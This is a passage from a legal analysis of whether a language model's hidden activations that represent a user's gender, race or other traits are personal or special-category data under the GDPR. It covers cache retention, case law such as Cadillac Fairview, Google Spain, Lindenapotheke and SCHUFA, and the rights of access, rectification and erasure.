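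Providers often keep this key-value cache after the reply is complete. If Elena sends a follow-up question ten minutes later, the new input includes the whole earlier conversation, and the server can load the saved numbers instead of processing that text again. The lifetimes below come from the developer documentation of OpenAI (its guide to prompt caching), Anthropic (*Prompt caching*), Microsoft (*Prompt caching*) and DeepSeek (*KV cache*).

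| Provider | How long the cache lasts | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours for a higher fee; 24 hours at most | Can include encrypted storage on the machines that run the model |
| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour | Memory |
| Microsoft Azure | Usually 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and at most an hour after last use; up to 24 hours on an extended setting | Memory, or local storage on the extended setting |
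| DeepSeek | Usually a few hours to a few days after it falls out of use | Hard disk |

Elena's message is only thirty tokens long, and OpenAI's recent models require at least 1,024 tokens for caching. But the career company's instructions to the model and the earlier conversation count towards that minimum. If the total reaches it, the cached text by default runs to the end of the user's latest message, where the auditor's probe read the activations.

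The cache does not contain *h*, and computing *k* and *v* may discard some of the information in *h*. An auditor would have to train a probe on the cached numbers to find out whether Elena's gender is still recoverable. There is some reason to expect that it is, at least if the representation affects the advice. Anything computed from her message can reach the later words of the reply only through the keys and values, apart from the words already written.

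OpenAI's *Your data* lists these cached numbers under "application state", a type of data the company may store. OpenRouter describes a debate over whether automatic caching is compatible with "zero data retention", an option in which a provider agrees not to keep customers' content. Anthropic treats its own caching as compatible. That debate is about what providers promise their customers. It does not affect whether caching is processing under the GDPR, because Article 4(2) lists storage as a form of processing.

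The GDPR doesn't set a minimum duration for processing. A company that deletes personal data immediately has still processed them, and the deletion is also processing. Colorado's rule on inferences, by contrast, includes a time limit.

### Cameras that delete the face

The closest precedent involves cameras that estimate people's age and sex and then delete the picture. In 2018 Cadillac Fairview, a large Canadian property company, ran such cameras inside the touch-screen maps at 12 of its shopping malls. The privacy commissioners of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia extracted data from one of the maps and obtained the database behind the system. They published their findings in *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020).

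When a face came into view, the software held a photograph of it for a few milliseconds. A face recognition program called FaceNet converted the photograph into a list of numbers. The software also estimated the probability that the person was male or female and belonged to each of eight age groups, then overwrote the photograph. In one sample, it estimated a 54% probability for ages 38 to 43 and 33% for ages 48 to 53, and in another, a 90% probability of "male".

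Cadillac Fairview argued that it had never captured anything because all this happened in real time, and that the age and gender estimates were anonymous. The commissioners accepted that the photographs lasted only milliseconds, but held that taking them was still a collection of personal information. They distinguished an earlier court case in which an employer had collected nothing because its tape recorder failed to record any sound, noting that the mall's cameras had worked.

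The company's contractor had kept 5,061,324 of FaceNet's lists of numbers, together with the age and gender estimates, the location and the time, although the company had also told the commissioners that it kept only the estimates. The contractor could not explain why it had kept this data, because the programmer responsible had left. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used the numbers to identify shoppers, but they held that creating the numbers was a "distinct and additional" collection and use of personal information, even though the photographs no longer existed.

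This finding helps Elena in two ways. FaceNet's output resembles an activation vector, since both are lists of unlabelled numbers that a neural network computes and people do not normally read. The commissioners also treated the derived numbers separately from the photograph, much as Elena wants to separate the representation of her gender from her message. But they did so because the numbers could distinguish one face from another. They did not suggest that the possibility of reading a shopper's gender from the numbers made them personal information.

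The commissioners accepted that age and gender estimates would not be personal information on their own. They considered the estimates personal because the contractor had stored them with the face numbers, location and time, which together could identify someone. Elena's company could not rely on that concession, since her account already identifies her.

The Canadian findings do not bind European authorities, and Cadillac Fairview never accepted them, although it had already stopped using the cameras. The commissioners' reasoning on duration should still apply fairly well under the GDPR. They noted that the Canadian statutes they were applying do not require personal information to be "recorded", and the GDPR has no such requirement for automated processing.

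The CNIL, France's data protection authority, reached a similar position in July 2022 on "augmented" cameras, which analyse their images automatically. One summary, *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*, reports its concern that automated analysis can lead to personal data being processed on a massive scale. The CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), which accompanies the position, states that these cameras generally capture and analyse personal data and must comply with data protection law. It recommends deleting the source images almost immediately as a safeguard, but doing so does not exempt the cameras from the law. According to IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, the 2022 draft took the same position because the GDPR covers every kind of processing, including anonymisation.

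The CNIL relaxes the rules for statistics. A metro operator may use cameras to measure crowding and direct passengers to the emptiest carriages. If it keeps no images and meets some further conditions, it can set aside passengers' right to object, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The results must be anonymous totals, and the processing cannot be intended to make an immediate decision. A chatbot that represents one customer's gender and immediately uses it in its reply to her would not meet those conditions.

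In 2025 the CNIL considered cameras in tobacco shops that estimate customers' ages. The cameras reportedly neither stored nor transmitted images. According to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025), the CNIL nevertheless concluded that their use failed the GDPR's tests of necessity and proportionality. Since those tests apply only to the processing of personal data, the CNIL must have considered the analysis to be processing even without storage.

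### Does it matter that nobody asked for the inference?

The mall and tobacco-shop cameras were meant to estimate age or sex, whereas Elena's company only wanted career advice. The CJEU dealt with a similar lack of interest in personal data in *Google Spain* (2014). Google searches for Mario Costeja González returned links to 1998 newspaper notices about an auction of property to recover his social security debts. Google argued that it was not processing personal data, because its search engine handled everything on the web without picking out information about people.

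The court disagreed. Google's software collected, organised and stored the pages and made them available to users, and some of those pages contained personal data. This was processing even though Google handled all information the same way, without distinguishing personal data from the rest.

The Advocate General had proposed a test that would have favored Elena's company. A controller would have to know that it was handling personal data and intend to process them as such, not merely as computer code. The court instead held that Google was a controller because it decided the purposes and means of its search engine. Elena's company likewise decides whether and why to run a language model on her message.

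*Google Spain* therefore defeats the argument that processing has to be deliberate, although intention may matter differently under Article 9. It gives less support to the claim that the representation is itself an item of data. Costeja González's name and debts were on the newspaper's page in plain text before Google copied it, so the information clearly existed even though Google was indifferent to it. In Elena's case, whether the information exists is part of the dispute.

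### Can a company profile someone by accident?

Intention matters more for profiling, because Article 4(4) requires the use of personal data "to evaluate" someone. That phrase could describe what the controller is trying to do or what the processing actually does.

The Article 29 Working Party's guidelines support the narrower reading, on which evaluation has to be the objective. In their example, a business that sorts its customers by age or gender to get an overall picture of its clientele is not profiling them if it draws no conclusions about any individual. Requiring this objective also keeps the concept of profiling from becoming too broad, since a program that adjusts its answers to a customer's vocabulary might otherwise be profiling everyone who uses it.

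On the wider reading, a company profiles people whenever its software evaluates them, even if the company did not intend it. Article 4(4) covers "any form of automated processing" and does not mention the controller's intentions. The narrower reading could also, oddly, treat two firms differently when their customers receive identical advice. If one firm trained a model to predict customers' gender so that it could tailor its advice, and another firm's model learned to do the same without anyone planning it, only the first firm would be profiling its customers.

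The wider reading also needs a limit, and the word "use" could provide one. If a representation has no effect on the reply, it is hard to argue that the company has used the representation to evaluate the customer. Steering experiments would then be relevant to whether profiling had occurred.

The choice between these readings would matter if Elena asked the chatbot to shorten a cover letter. Suppose the model represents her as female and, partly for that reason, makes the letter more modest. The company meant to shorten the letter, not to evaluate Elena, so it would be profiling her only on the wider reading.

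The lack of intent probably matters less for career advice. A chatbot cannot suggest suitable jobs without assessing what Elena might enjoy or do well, and Article 4(4) lists both interests and performance at work as things profiling can evaluate. The company's reply that it only wanted to give advice is therefore weak. It may not have planned for her gender to affect the evaluation, but it meant to evaluate her suitability for different jobs.

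### A clerk's first impression

The company could also compare its chatbot to a clerk. Elena walks into an employment agency, and the clerk takes her for a woman of about forty without much money. This impression may affect which vacancies the clerk mentions. Yet the GDPR gives Elena no right to a copy of the impression, and the agency needs no legal basis for it.

Article 2(1) excludes the clerk's impression from the GDPR. The regulation applies to processing "wholly or partly by automated means", and to other processing only if the data belong to a filing system or are intended to. The impression is neither automated nor filed. If the clerk typed "female, about 40, low income" into the agency's database, the exclusion would no longer apply.

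The clerk's impression is outside the GDPR because the clerk formed it without automated means. An impression can still be information about a person, and the CJEU has treated an examiner's written opinion of a candidate as personal data. A language model computes its representation entirely by automated means, so the representation is not excluded on that ground.

A model can apply the same pattern to everyone who uses it, while a clerk's assumptions affect only the customers at one desk. Anyone with Elena's message and the model's weights can also compute the representation again, but a colleague cannot copy the clerk's impression. These differences weaken the company's possible reply that it is unfair to regulate software for something people do all the time.

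The comparison is more persuasive on whether the inference is a separate activity, because people would not usually describe noticing a customer's gender as separate from serving her. Article 2(1) determines whether the GDPR covers an activity, but not where one activity ends and another begins.

### One operation or several?

Even if these objections are right, processing still occurs, because the company runs software on Elena's message, which is personal data. At most, they weaken the claim that forming the representation is separate processing. Article 4(2) allows either view, since processing can be a single operation or a set of operations.

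The company's case is strongest when the server overwrites everything as soon as the reply is complete, because the representation then exists only while the chatbot is answering. The lack of intention also helps the company. The GDPR requires controllers to specify a purpose for their processing, and a representation nobody planned has no purpose apart from the advice, so it seems natural to treat the two as part of the same set of operations.

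Caching weakens that case. A provider that keeps the keys and values for 12 hours is storing them after the advice has been given, to make later requests faster and cheaper. This is a further operation with its own purpose. It still does not prove that the provider is storing a separate fact about Elena's gender, since the provider could describe the cache as a processed copy of the conversation.

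If the company ran a probe on Elena's messages and saved the results, even to check its advice for bias, neither objection would apply. It would be computing her gender on purpose and keeping the result after the activations were gone.

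## Do inferred race, religion or health get stricter protection?

Elena's company can argue that it never meant to infer anything about her, but that argument is much weaker for traits such as race, religion and health, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly. The CJEU has held that data can fall under Article 9 if someone could deduce such a trait from them, even if nobody has tried. If we take that literally, the activations hardly matter, because a surname in the user's message may already be enough. The UK regulator instead looks at what the company intends, which would leave most inferences that are never put into words outside the stricter rules.

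### Which traits are on the list

Article 9(1) covers data that reveal someone's race or ethnic origin, their religion or philosophical beliefs, their political opinions, or whether they belong to a trade union. It also covers genetic data, data on health, sex life or sexual orientation, and biometric data, such as fingerprints, used to identify a person. The list doesn't include gender, age, education, income or class, so all four attributes in Chen and colleagues' experiment get only the GDPR's ordinary protection. Race, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti probed for, is on the list.

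The stricter protection, in Article 9, is a ban with exceptions. A company can often justify processing ordinary personal data by its legitimate interests or its contract with the customer. Article 9 has no general exception for either, so a company running a career chatbot would usually need the customer's explicit consent.

A trait that Article 9 does not list can also reveal one that it does. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in *What is special category data?* that pregnancy, disability and gender reassignment may count as special category data insofar as they reveal something about health. It also gives the example of a statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y, which reveals both men's sexual orientation. Similarly, if Elena mentions her wife, that remark and the model's representation of her as female would together reveal her sexual orientation, although Article 9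 does not protect her gender alone.

### Four rulings on indirect data

The CJEU first dealt with such a deduction in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called *OT* after the claimant. OT, who ran a publicly funded environmental body in Lithuania, had not filed a required declaration of private interests. The declaration had to name his spouse or partner, and an ethics commission would have published most of it online. The Lithuanian court worried that a partner's name could reveal that the person filing the declaration lived with someone of the same sex.

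The CJEU held that publishing data "liable to disclose indirectly" a person's sexual orientation counts as processing special category data. It did not require anyone to have deduced the person's orientation, and nobody could have deduced OT's from his declaration because he had never filed one.

The court applied the same broad test to data "revealing" race or religion and data "concerning" health or sexual orientation. The wording of Article 9 could support a narrower view of the second group, because "concerning" seems to require a closer link between the data and the trait. On this point, an inference about race is easier to bring under Article 9, since the court accepted that "revealing" naturally includes data from which someone has to deduce the trait.

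*Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned Facebook's collection of data on its users' visits to other websites and apps, some of which related to listed traits, as a political party's site would. Meta linked the visits to users' Facebook accounts and used the data. The CJEU held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company is trying to obtain it. Again, Meta did not need to have drawn any inference. But the CJEU left the German court to check whether the data "actually allow" someone to learn a listed trait, so it is not enough that someone could conceivably deduce one.

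*Lindenapotheke* (2024) involved a weaker link between the data and the trait. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued. Customers entered their names, delivery addresses and details of the medicines, but any of them might have been buying for somebody else. The CJEU still held that the orders were health data, because it is "sufficient" that data are capable of revealing someone's health through "collation or deduction". The court required only a degree of probability that the medicine was for the customer, and did not say how high it must be. Its Advocate General had taken the opposite view, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision*.

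The fourth case, *Russmedia* (2025), concerned an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely suggested that a woman offered sexual services. According to Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025), the CJEU found that Article 9 covers data that indirectly reveal a protected characteristic, and that it didn't matter that the claim was untrue. The case required less deduction than the other three because the advertisement presented the claim to its readers. It therefore does little to settle whether Article 9 applies when an inference is possible but nobody has stated anything.

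*Russmedia* makes it harder for a company to rely on never having looked for sensitive data. The ruling, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *CJEU Case C-492/23*, requires the marketplace to identify advertisements that contain sensitive data before it publishes them. It must then refuse any that concern someone other than the advertiser, unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. However, the court was concerned with readable text that strangers could post anonymously for anyone to see and copy. A chatbot's reply to one customer does not carry the same risk, and requiring a company to check activations would go well beyond requiring it to check advertisements.

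### A limit from a doping case

The broadest reading of these rulings became less secure in July 2026. In *Case C-474/24* (2026), four athletes objected to Austrian anti-doping bodies publishing their names, their bans and the reasons for the bans. The announcements named the banned substance, and an Austrian court asked whether that made the announcements health data.

The CJEU repeated that data qualify for stricter protection if they can reveal a listed trait by deduction. But it held that the name of a banned substance found in an athlete's body is "generally insufficient" to reveal anything about the athlete's health. The name may do so when combined with other information, for instance that the athlete took the substance for a medical condition but had not applied for permission.

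This is not easy to reconcile with *Lindenapotheke*, because a substance in someone's body would seem to reveal more about their health than a box of tablets they may have bought for a relative. The difference may be that people usually buy medicine because somebody is ill, whereas athletes often take banned substances to win. If so, the court is asking how well the data support each deduction, and some deductions are too weak to count. It has not explained how strong that support must be.

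### The British test

The ICO applies the UK's version of the GDPR, which has the same list of special categories. Under its guidance, inferred data count as special category data if the controller intends to infer a listed trait or to treat someone differently on the basis of such an inference. If either condition is met, the controller's confidence in the inference does not matter.

The ICO says that many surnames are associated with an ethnicity or religion, but that a company does not need to satisfy Article 9 just to keep customers' names in a database. It also gives the example of a social media user who posts that they are at a place of worship. The post alone is unlikely to be special category data, but it becomes so if the platform infers the user's religion from it or targets adverts accordingly.

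Until April 2024, the ICO also considered how certain an inference was. An inference made with "a reasonable degree of certainty" counted as special category data, but an "educated guess" did not. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO publishes new guidance on special category data* reported this test and warned that the boundary between the two would be unclear. A probe would have made the problem obvious, because it produces an exact probability and the guidance gave no threshold to compare it with. The ICO removed certainty from the test, and repeated the intention test in its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*. It is reviewing its main guidance because of a 2025 change in the law.

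On this test, an unverbalised inference would normally fall outside Article 9. The career company does not intend its model to represent anyone's race or to vary its advice by race. Its position would be weaker if it discovered that the model did both and left it running. The company would then know that it was treating people differently, but knowledge is not quite the same as intention, and the guidance does not cover this situation. The customer could also rely on the guidance's statement that "any form of profiling which infers things like ethnicity" involves special category data. That statement does not mention intention, although in context it probably assumes that the controller meant to make the inference.

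In the EU, the EDPB's *Guidelines 8/2020 on the targeting of social media users* (2020) similarly treat a statement about visiting a religious place as generally not sensitive in itself, according to Bird & Bird. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, notes that the guidelines do count assumptions and inferences about listed traits as sensitive in certain contexts. This approach emphasises what a platform does with the data. But the guidelines predate all the rulings above, and *Meta* held that the controller's aim is irrelevant. The ICO's test is therefore a poor guide to EU law, although the EDPB's example could still hold on the ground that one visit reveals too little.

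### A surname in a prompt

Suppose Marcus Washington, a customer in Dublin, gives the career chatbot his full name and asks for ideas for his next job. The surname Washington is much more common among Black Americans than White Americans. An auditor's probe of the activations assigns "Black" a probability of 0.9. Whether this inference gets stricter protection depends heavily on which test applies.

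| Situation | A possible inference is enough | Someone or something must have made the inference | The company must intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company stores the surname | Covered, if the name reveals enough | Not covered | Not covered |
| The model answers without representing race | Covered, if the message reveals enough | Not covered | Not covered |
| The model represents race, but the advice does not change | No different from the row above | Covered, if unread activations can count as an inference | Not covered |
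| The representation changes the advice, though nobody planned it | No different from the row above | Covered, with better evidence of an inference | Probably not covered |
| The company adjusts advice by race on purpose | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If it is enough that a deduction is possible, the status of Marcus's message depends only on what someone could deduce from it. That status would be the same if the company ran a simple keyword search on the message, or stored it and never opened it. An auditor might still offer the probe's result as evidence that the deduction is possible, but a word-count classifier trained on names would work just as well and would not require access to the model's internals. Garg's objection that a probe may only be picking up what the wording reveals would not help the company here, because the message's status depends on what its wording reveals.

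The doping case suggests that a surname alone may not be enough. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did very well on surnames, but they used names with a predominant race, which many names lack. Even a surname typical of one race only makes a person's race more or less likely. Marcus would have a better case if his message also mentioned that he volunteers with an association of Black nurses. A language model can combine several such weak clues in one message, including some a human reader would miss.

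If Article 9 requires an actual inference, the case could depend on the activations. The surname would be ordinary personal data when Marcus typed it, and the representation would be the first data in the company's systems specifically about his race. The earlier disputes about unread numbers, and about whether the model or the probe made the inference, would then matter more. If Marcus won them, the company would have processed special category data without asking for consent. Under *Meta*, it would make no difference that the company had not meant to, even if the inference was wrong and Marcus was White.

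For now, the CJEU's wording supports the first of these tests. None of its rulings requires an actual inference, and in *Lindenapotheke* the court expressly said that capability is sufficient. Yet the court has not ruled on a surname alone, and in each case an additional fact made the deduction more realistic or more harmful. OT's partner would have appeared in an online declaration, Meta was linking visits to profiles, and the pharmacy's customers had ordered particular medicines. A court that wanted to protect Marcus without covering every customer list could treat the model's inference as the additional fact, but it would then be developing the case law rather than simply applying it.

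### Does this make everything sensitive?

Many people object that a test based on what someone could deduce has no clear limit. Someone could deduce two men's sexual orientation from their booking of a double room, or a customer's religion from a delivery of kosher food. The hotel and the supermarket might then need explicit consent for an ordinary transaction. The German law firm HÄRTING, in *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, describes the CJEU's reading of Article 9 as "extremely broad". CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), a report from a data policy think tank, argues that such readings do not protect people better, because they divert companies' limited compliance resources from the risks that matter.

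Language models strengthen the objection. If data are sensitive whenever someone could deduce a listed trait from them, more data become sensitive as deduction improves, even if the law and the data stay the same. For example, a spelling habit that meant nothing to a human reader in 2016 might let a model guess the writer's ethnic background today. An article on Verfassungsblog (2025) similarly notes that it is difficult to decide what data can "reveal" when AI can make anything relevant.

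The CJEU answers that covering only explicit statements would defeat the purpose of Article 9. A company could then avoid the ban by working out its customers' illnesses from their shopping records. The court has also pointed out that companies can still process sensitive data if they have consent or another exception applies. A pharmacy can rely on an exception for healthcare in certain cases, but the exceptions are less helpful to a hotel or a company running a career chatbot.

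The doping case offers a more practical reply, since it shows that the court will reject a deduction the data do not support well enough. This should exclude many surnames and spelling habits from the category. The category could still grow, though, because a model may eventually combine enough weak clues to support the deduction very well.

Requiring an actual inference would limit the category more firmly. The hotel could take the booking, and Article 9 would apply only if its software then classified the guests. This fits the intuition that the harm comes from using or exposing someone's race or religion, not from holding a name. But the stricter protection would then depend on events inside a model, which Marcus cannot see. Checking for them is also legally difficult, because a test for representations of race is likely to involve data about race.

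The ICO's test depends on what a company intends, which makes it the easiest for companies to apply, since they know their own intentions. It is also the least useful against inferences that a model never puts into words, because companies don't plan them.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 9

A leaked November 2025 draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have settled the matter in the companies' favour by limiting most of Article 9 to data that "directly reveal" a listed trait. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that this would have removed the stricter protection from traits derived through profiling and inference. Article 9 would still have covered a statement such as "I am Muslim", but not a record of visits to a health clinic. It also would not have covered Marcus's surname or the model's representation of his race.

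The Commission dropped that limit from its official proposal (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, who chaired the EDPB, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the proposal's new Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception to the ban on processing sensitive data, covering data that end up in AI training sets. That would help a developer whose training text mentions people's illnesses or religions. A representation of Marcus's race did not come from a training set and exists only once the model processes his message. The exception would therefore help the career company only if the final wording also covered sensitive data that arise while a system is in use.

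## What would providers have to do if the law applied?

If a court ruled that the model's representation of Elena as female is personal data in its own right, the company would owe her duties covering that representation as well as her message. It could meet some of these duties, such as assessing risks in advance, by testing the model on invented users. Elena's individual rights would be much harder to satisfy, because the company would have to find an inference that is usually gone by the time she asks about it.

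### A legal basis for an inference nobody planned

Article 6 of the GDPR allows processing only on one of six legal bases. The company could ask for consent, but it would more likely rely on its contract with Elena or on its legitimate interests.

The contract covers whatever is necessary to perform it. The representation is necessary in the sense that the company can't run this model without producing its activations, but not in the sense that the job requires it, since a careers adviser can advise a client without considering their gender. A court that has already treated the representation as a separate item of data may well expect it to have its own justification.

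To rely on legitimate interests, the company has to weigh its interests against Elena's, and Recital 47 makes her reasonable expectations part of the balance. Evidence on what users accept is limited. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences that a research tool had drawn from their own chat histories. The participants were more curious than distressed, although most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or distorted, while others were right but concerned things the participants didn't think the system needed to know. They were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider making and using inferences, and much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps getting them.

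That helps a company that uses an inference only to answer the customer. But 18 people is a small sample, and they reacted to sentences the tool wrote, which may differ from anything ChatGPT represented while answering them. Someone who doesn't mind a chatbot guessing her gender may still mind if the guess changes which jobs it suggests.

### What was the inference for?

Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process them further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, October 2026) applies a similar principle in Indian law to inferences made by AI agents. In the book's example, a borrower gives a lender her name and address for a loan, and the lender's AI agent infers from them that she is probably a woman in a small town. The lender's privacy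 notice does not mention gender. The book argues that inferring is processing and that "loan servicing" does not obviously include inferring protected attributes. It concludes that the inference is unlawful because nobody told her of that purpose, whether or not the lender then discriminates. India's Data Protection Board has not ruled on this argument.

The argument is harder to make in Europe. Darapaneni and colleagues note that the GDPR permits using data for a new purpose if it is compatible with the original one, while the Indian statute has no such test. The argument may also be too broad, since it could mean that any chatbot that reads a first name is breaking the law. A model can also have an innocent use for gender. If Elena writes in Italian, the chatbot needs to choose between masculine and feminine forms when it addresses her. She would probably expect it to use her gender for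 grammar, but not to decide which careers to suggest. A rule about how the company uses the representation could allow the first use and forbid the second, while a ban on forming the representation would prevent both.

Article 5 also limits personal data to what is necessary (data minimisation). Darapaneni and colleagues suggest preventing an inference that has no purpose by instructing the agent not to make it, removing the details it is based on, or blocking actions based on it. Elena's company could replace her name with a code, but it couldn't remove her job, the other cue to her gender, from a request for career advice. To confirm that the measures had worked on Elena's own message, the company would have to probe it for gender, which would produce a more explicit record than the one it was trying to avoid. It could avoid this by testing the measures on invented customers instead.

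### Rights written with records in mind

Custers and Vrabec went through the GDPR's rights one by one and asked whether the wording of each covers inferred data.

| Right | Does it cover inferred data? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Articles 12–14) | Ambiguous | Article 14 might cover data that a company generates itself |
| Access (Article 15) | Partly | The GDPR mentions diagnoses as an example, but trade secrets and other people's rights can limit access |
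| Rectification (Article 16) | No | People often can't show that a statistical inference is wrong |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Yes | The right extends to inferences, though a company may be able to infer the same thing again |
| Restriction of processing (Article 18) | Yes, in connection with an objection | Someone who contests accuracy faces the same problem as with rectification |
| Portability (Article 20) | Probably not | It covers data that the person "provided" |
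| Objection and automated decisions (Articles 21–22) | Yes | Both articles mention profiling |

They argue that courts should read the rights more broadly, since otherwise people would mostly get back what they had told the company. They expect the practical difficulties to be manageable, because a company that can extract an inference to make a decision can also extract it for the person concerned. That is convincing for a credit score, which somebody has stored or sent to a lender, but not for activations, because a language model can use a representation without anyone extracting it.

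The CJEU has since settled the first row in customers' favour. In *Másdi* (November 2024), as DataGuidance reports, it held that an exception in Article 14 extends to data "generated by the controller itself". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it confirmed that such data fall under Article 14 generally. Article 14 requires a company to tell people which categories of data it processes, so Elena's company would need to find out what its model tends to infer. It could run probes on invented conversations and then say in a notice that the model may represent a user's gender, age or income. A company that writes one notice for all its account holders would struggle to use Article 14's exemption for disproportionate effort. But the notice would be the same for everyone, so it wouldn't tell Elena what the model had inferred about her.

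### Elena asks for her data

Elena uses the chatbot on 2 March and asks for a copy of her personal data on 20 March. The company finds her account details, the transcript and perhaps a saved note that she is a nurse. The activations no longer exist, and any cache has normally expired. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of the data "undergoing processing", but no representation of her gender is left to copy, even if one affected the advice she received.

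If she had asked ten minutes after the conversation, the cache might still have existed. The law firm Claeys & Engels summarises the CJEU's *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023) as requiring a "copy" to be a true and intelligible reproduction of all the data. A file of several million unlabelled numbers would be true but unintelligible. To make it intelligible, the company would need a probe trained on the cached numbers, and the probe's reading would be an interpretation rather than a reproduction. The company would also have to save the cache immediately, because the cache might last only an hour and the company has a month to answer.

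The GDPR doesn't require the company to keep the activations in case Elena asks for them. Under Recital 64, companies should not keep personal data solely to respond to possible requests, and keeping the activations for that reason would make the privacy problem worse. It would also take about 1.4 gigabytes of storage for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, because the 69,120 numbers per token add up to about 690 million, at two bytes each.

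Article 11 is sometimes relevant too, but it is narrower. If a company's purposes don't require it to identify someone, it needn't keep or obtain extra information to identify them just to comply with the GDPR. Custers and Vrabec point out that a company that can't tell whose data it holds therefore has no duty to erase the data on request. Article 11 would help a provider with a logged-out visitor, unless the visitor supplied enough information to be matched to a session. It doesn't help with Elena, because she has an account.

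### Running the conversation again

The company still has the transcript, so it could run Elena's message through the model again. With the same weights, instructions and saved notes, it would get practically the same activations as on 2 March. Randomness in choosing the words of the reply doesn't affect the activations at the end of her message, because the model computes them before it starts the reply. But if the company has replaced the model since then, the rerun will produce the new model's activations, which may differ from those on 2 March.

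A person who requests access to her data probably can't insist that the company rerun the model, because the right of access covers data the company has, and a rerun would regenerate data it no longer has. The recomputed activations would be new personal data if activations count as personal data. A probe's reading placed next to her name would very likely be new personal data too. Producing that reading to answer her request would be a separate purpose, and the company would need a legal basis for it.

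Marcus Washington's surname led the model to represent him as Black, and rerunning the model with a probe would create an explicit record about his race. The company could refuse on the ground that answering him would create more sensitive data than it had before. That reason is less convincing if he specifically asks for the rerun, since his request could serve as explicit consent. The company would then have to rely on the effort involved, or on the fact that Article 15 doesn't require it to create data.

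If the company rents its model, only the provider has the weights. The provider may have deleted the transcript, which the company still has, so the two would have to cooperate to find out what the model had represented.

### Can Andrea correct it?

Andrea, the male nurse whom the model represents as a woman, wants the company to correct the mistake. Custers and Vrabec explain why this is difficult for inferred data. Suppose a company infers people's taste in music with a method that is right 95% of the time. A customer in the other 5% can say the inference is wrong about her, while the company can say its method is sound and it has recorded the margin of error. It isn't clear who should win. Darapaneni and colleagues also find that neither European nor Indian law specifies how to show that a probabilistic inference is inaccurate.

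Gender is an easier case than taste in music or the risk of cancer, because Andrea knows the answer and the company has no good reason to dispute it. The company's better argument comes from the CJEU's judgment in *Nowak* (2017), which gave exam candidates a right to have data corrected, but not to correct their wrong answers afterwards. Accuracy depends on why someone collected the data, and an exam is meant to show what the candidate knew at the time, mistakes included. An examiner's comments would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if the comments failed to record what the examiner thought. A candidate who merely disagrees with the examiner cannot have the comments rectified.

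The company could say that the activations accurately reflect what the model computed, even though the model was wrong about Andrea. That defence is fairly good for a representation of his expertise, which resembles an examiner's judgement, but poor for a representation of his gender, which is a matter of fact. The purpose of the processing also favours Andrea, because mistaking him for a woman doesn't help the company advise him.

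Even if Andrea wins, the company would have little to correct, because the activations no longer exist and editing the weights would affect every other user. The company could save a note that he is a man and have the model read it before each conversation. This might improve the advice, but the company would then be storing his gender explicitly, even though it never stored the original inference.

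### Deleting and objecting

Erasure, by contrast, is easy but achieves almost nothing. Custers and Vrabec describe a town that deletes an entry from its database, only for a nightly update from the central government to restore it. Similarly, as long as Elena's company keeps her name and job, the model can form the same representation again. To erase the inference effectively, the company would have to delete the saved details and probably the transcript.

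People seem to want such controls even when an inference doesn't bother them. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, surveyed 155 EU residents and then let another 303, from 19 countries, test what GPT-4o associated with their names. The participants did not regard 87% of the outputs as privacy violations, yet 72% of them wanted to be able to erase or correct what the model generated about them. GPT-4o was right about sex or gender 94.4% of the time and about sexual orientation 82.9% of the time. These figures may overstate its unaided accuracy, because the test gave it the first two letters of each true answer, mixed in with 20 random alternatives. The participants also saw only inferences that the model had put into words, so the study can't show how they would feel about ones it never expressed.

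The right to object depends on the legal basis. As Custers and Vrabec explain, people can object when a company relies on legitimate interests or the public interest, and they have an absolute right to stop direct marketing. If Elena's company relies on its contract with her, she can't object to the representation under Article 21 unless the company uses it for direct marketing. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and the company would have to stop processing the representation unless it could justify continuing. The company has no setting that turns off the gender representation for one customer, but it could remove some of the cues from her messages, try to alter the activations, or stop using the model for her.

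### When is a score itself a decision?

Elena would have stronger rights if the model had made a decision about her. Article 22 restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. Such a decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can also demand human review and contest the outcome.

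SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no such decisions, because it only calculated the probability that someone would repay a loan and a bank then decided whether to lend. In December 2023 the CJEU disagreed. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* explains that the court held the score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, people would be left with a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score and the bank generally lacked the information to explain it.

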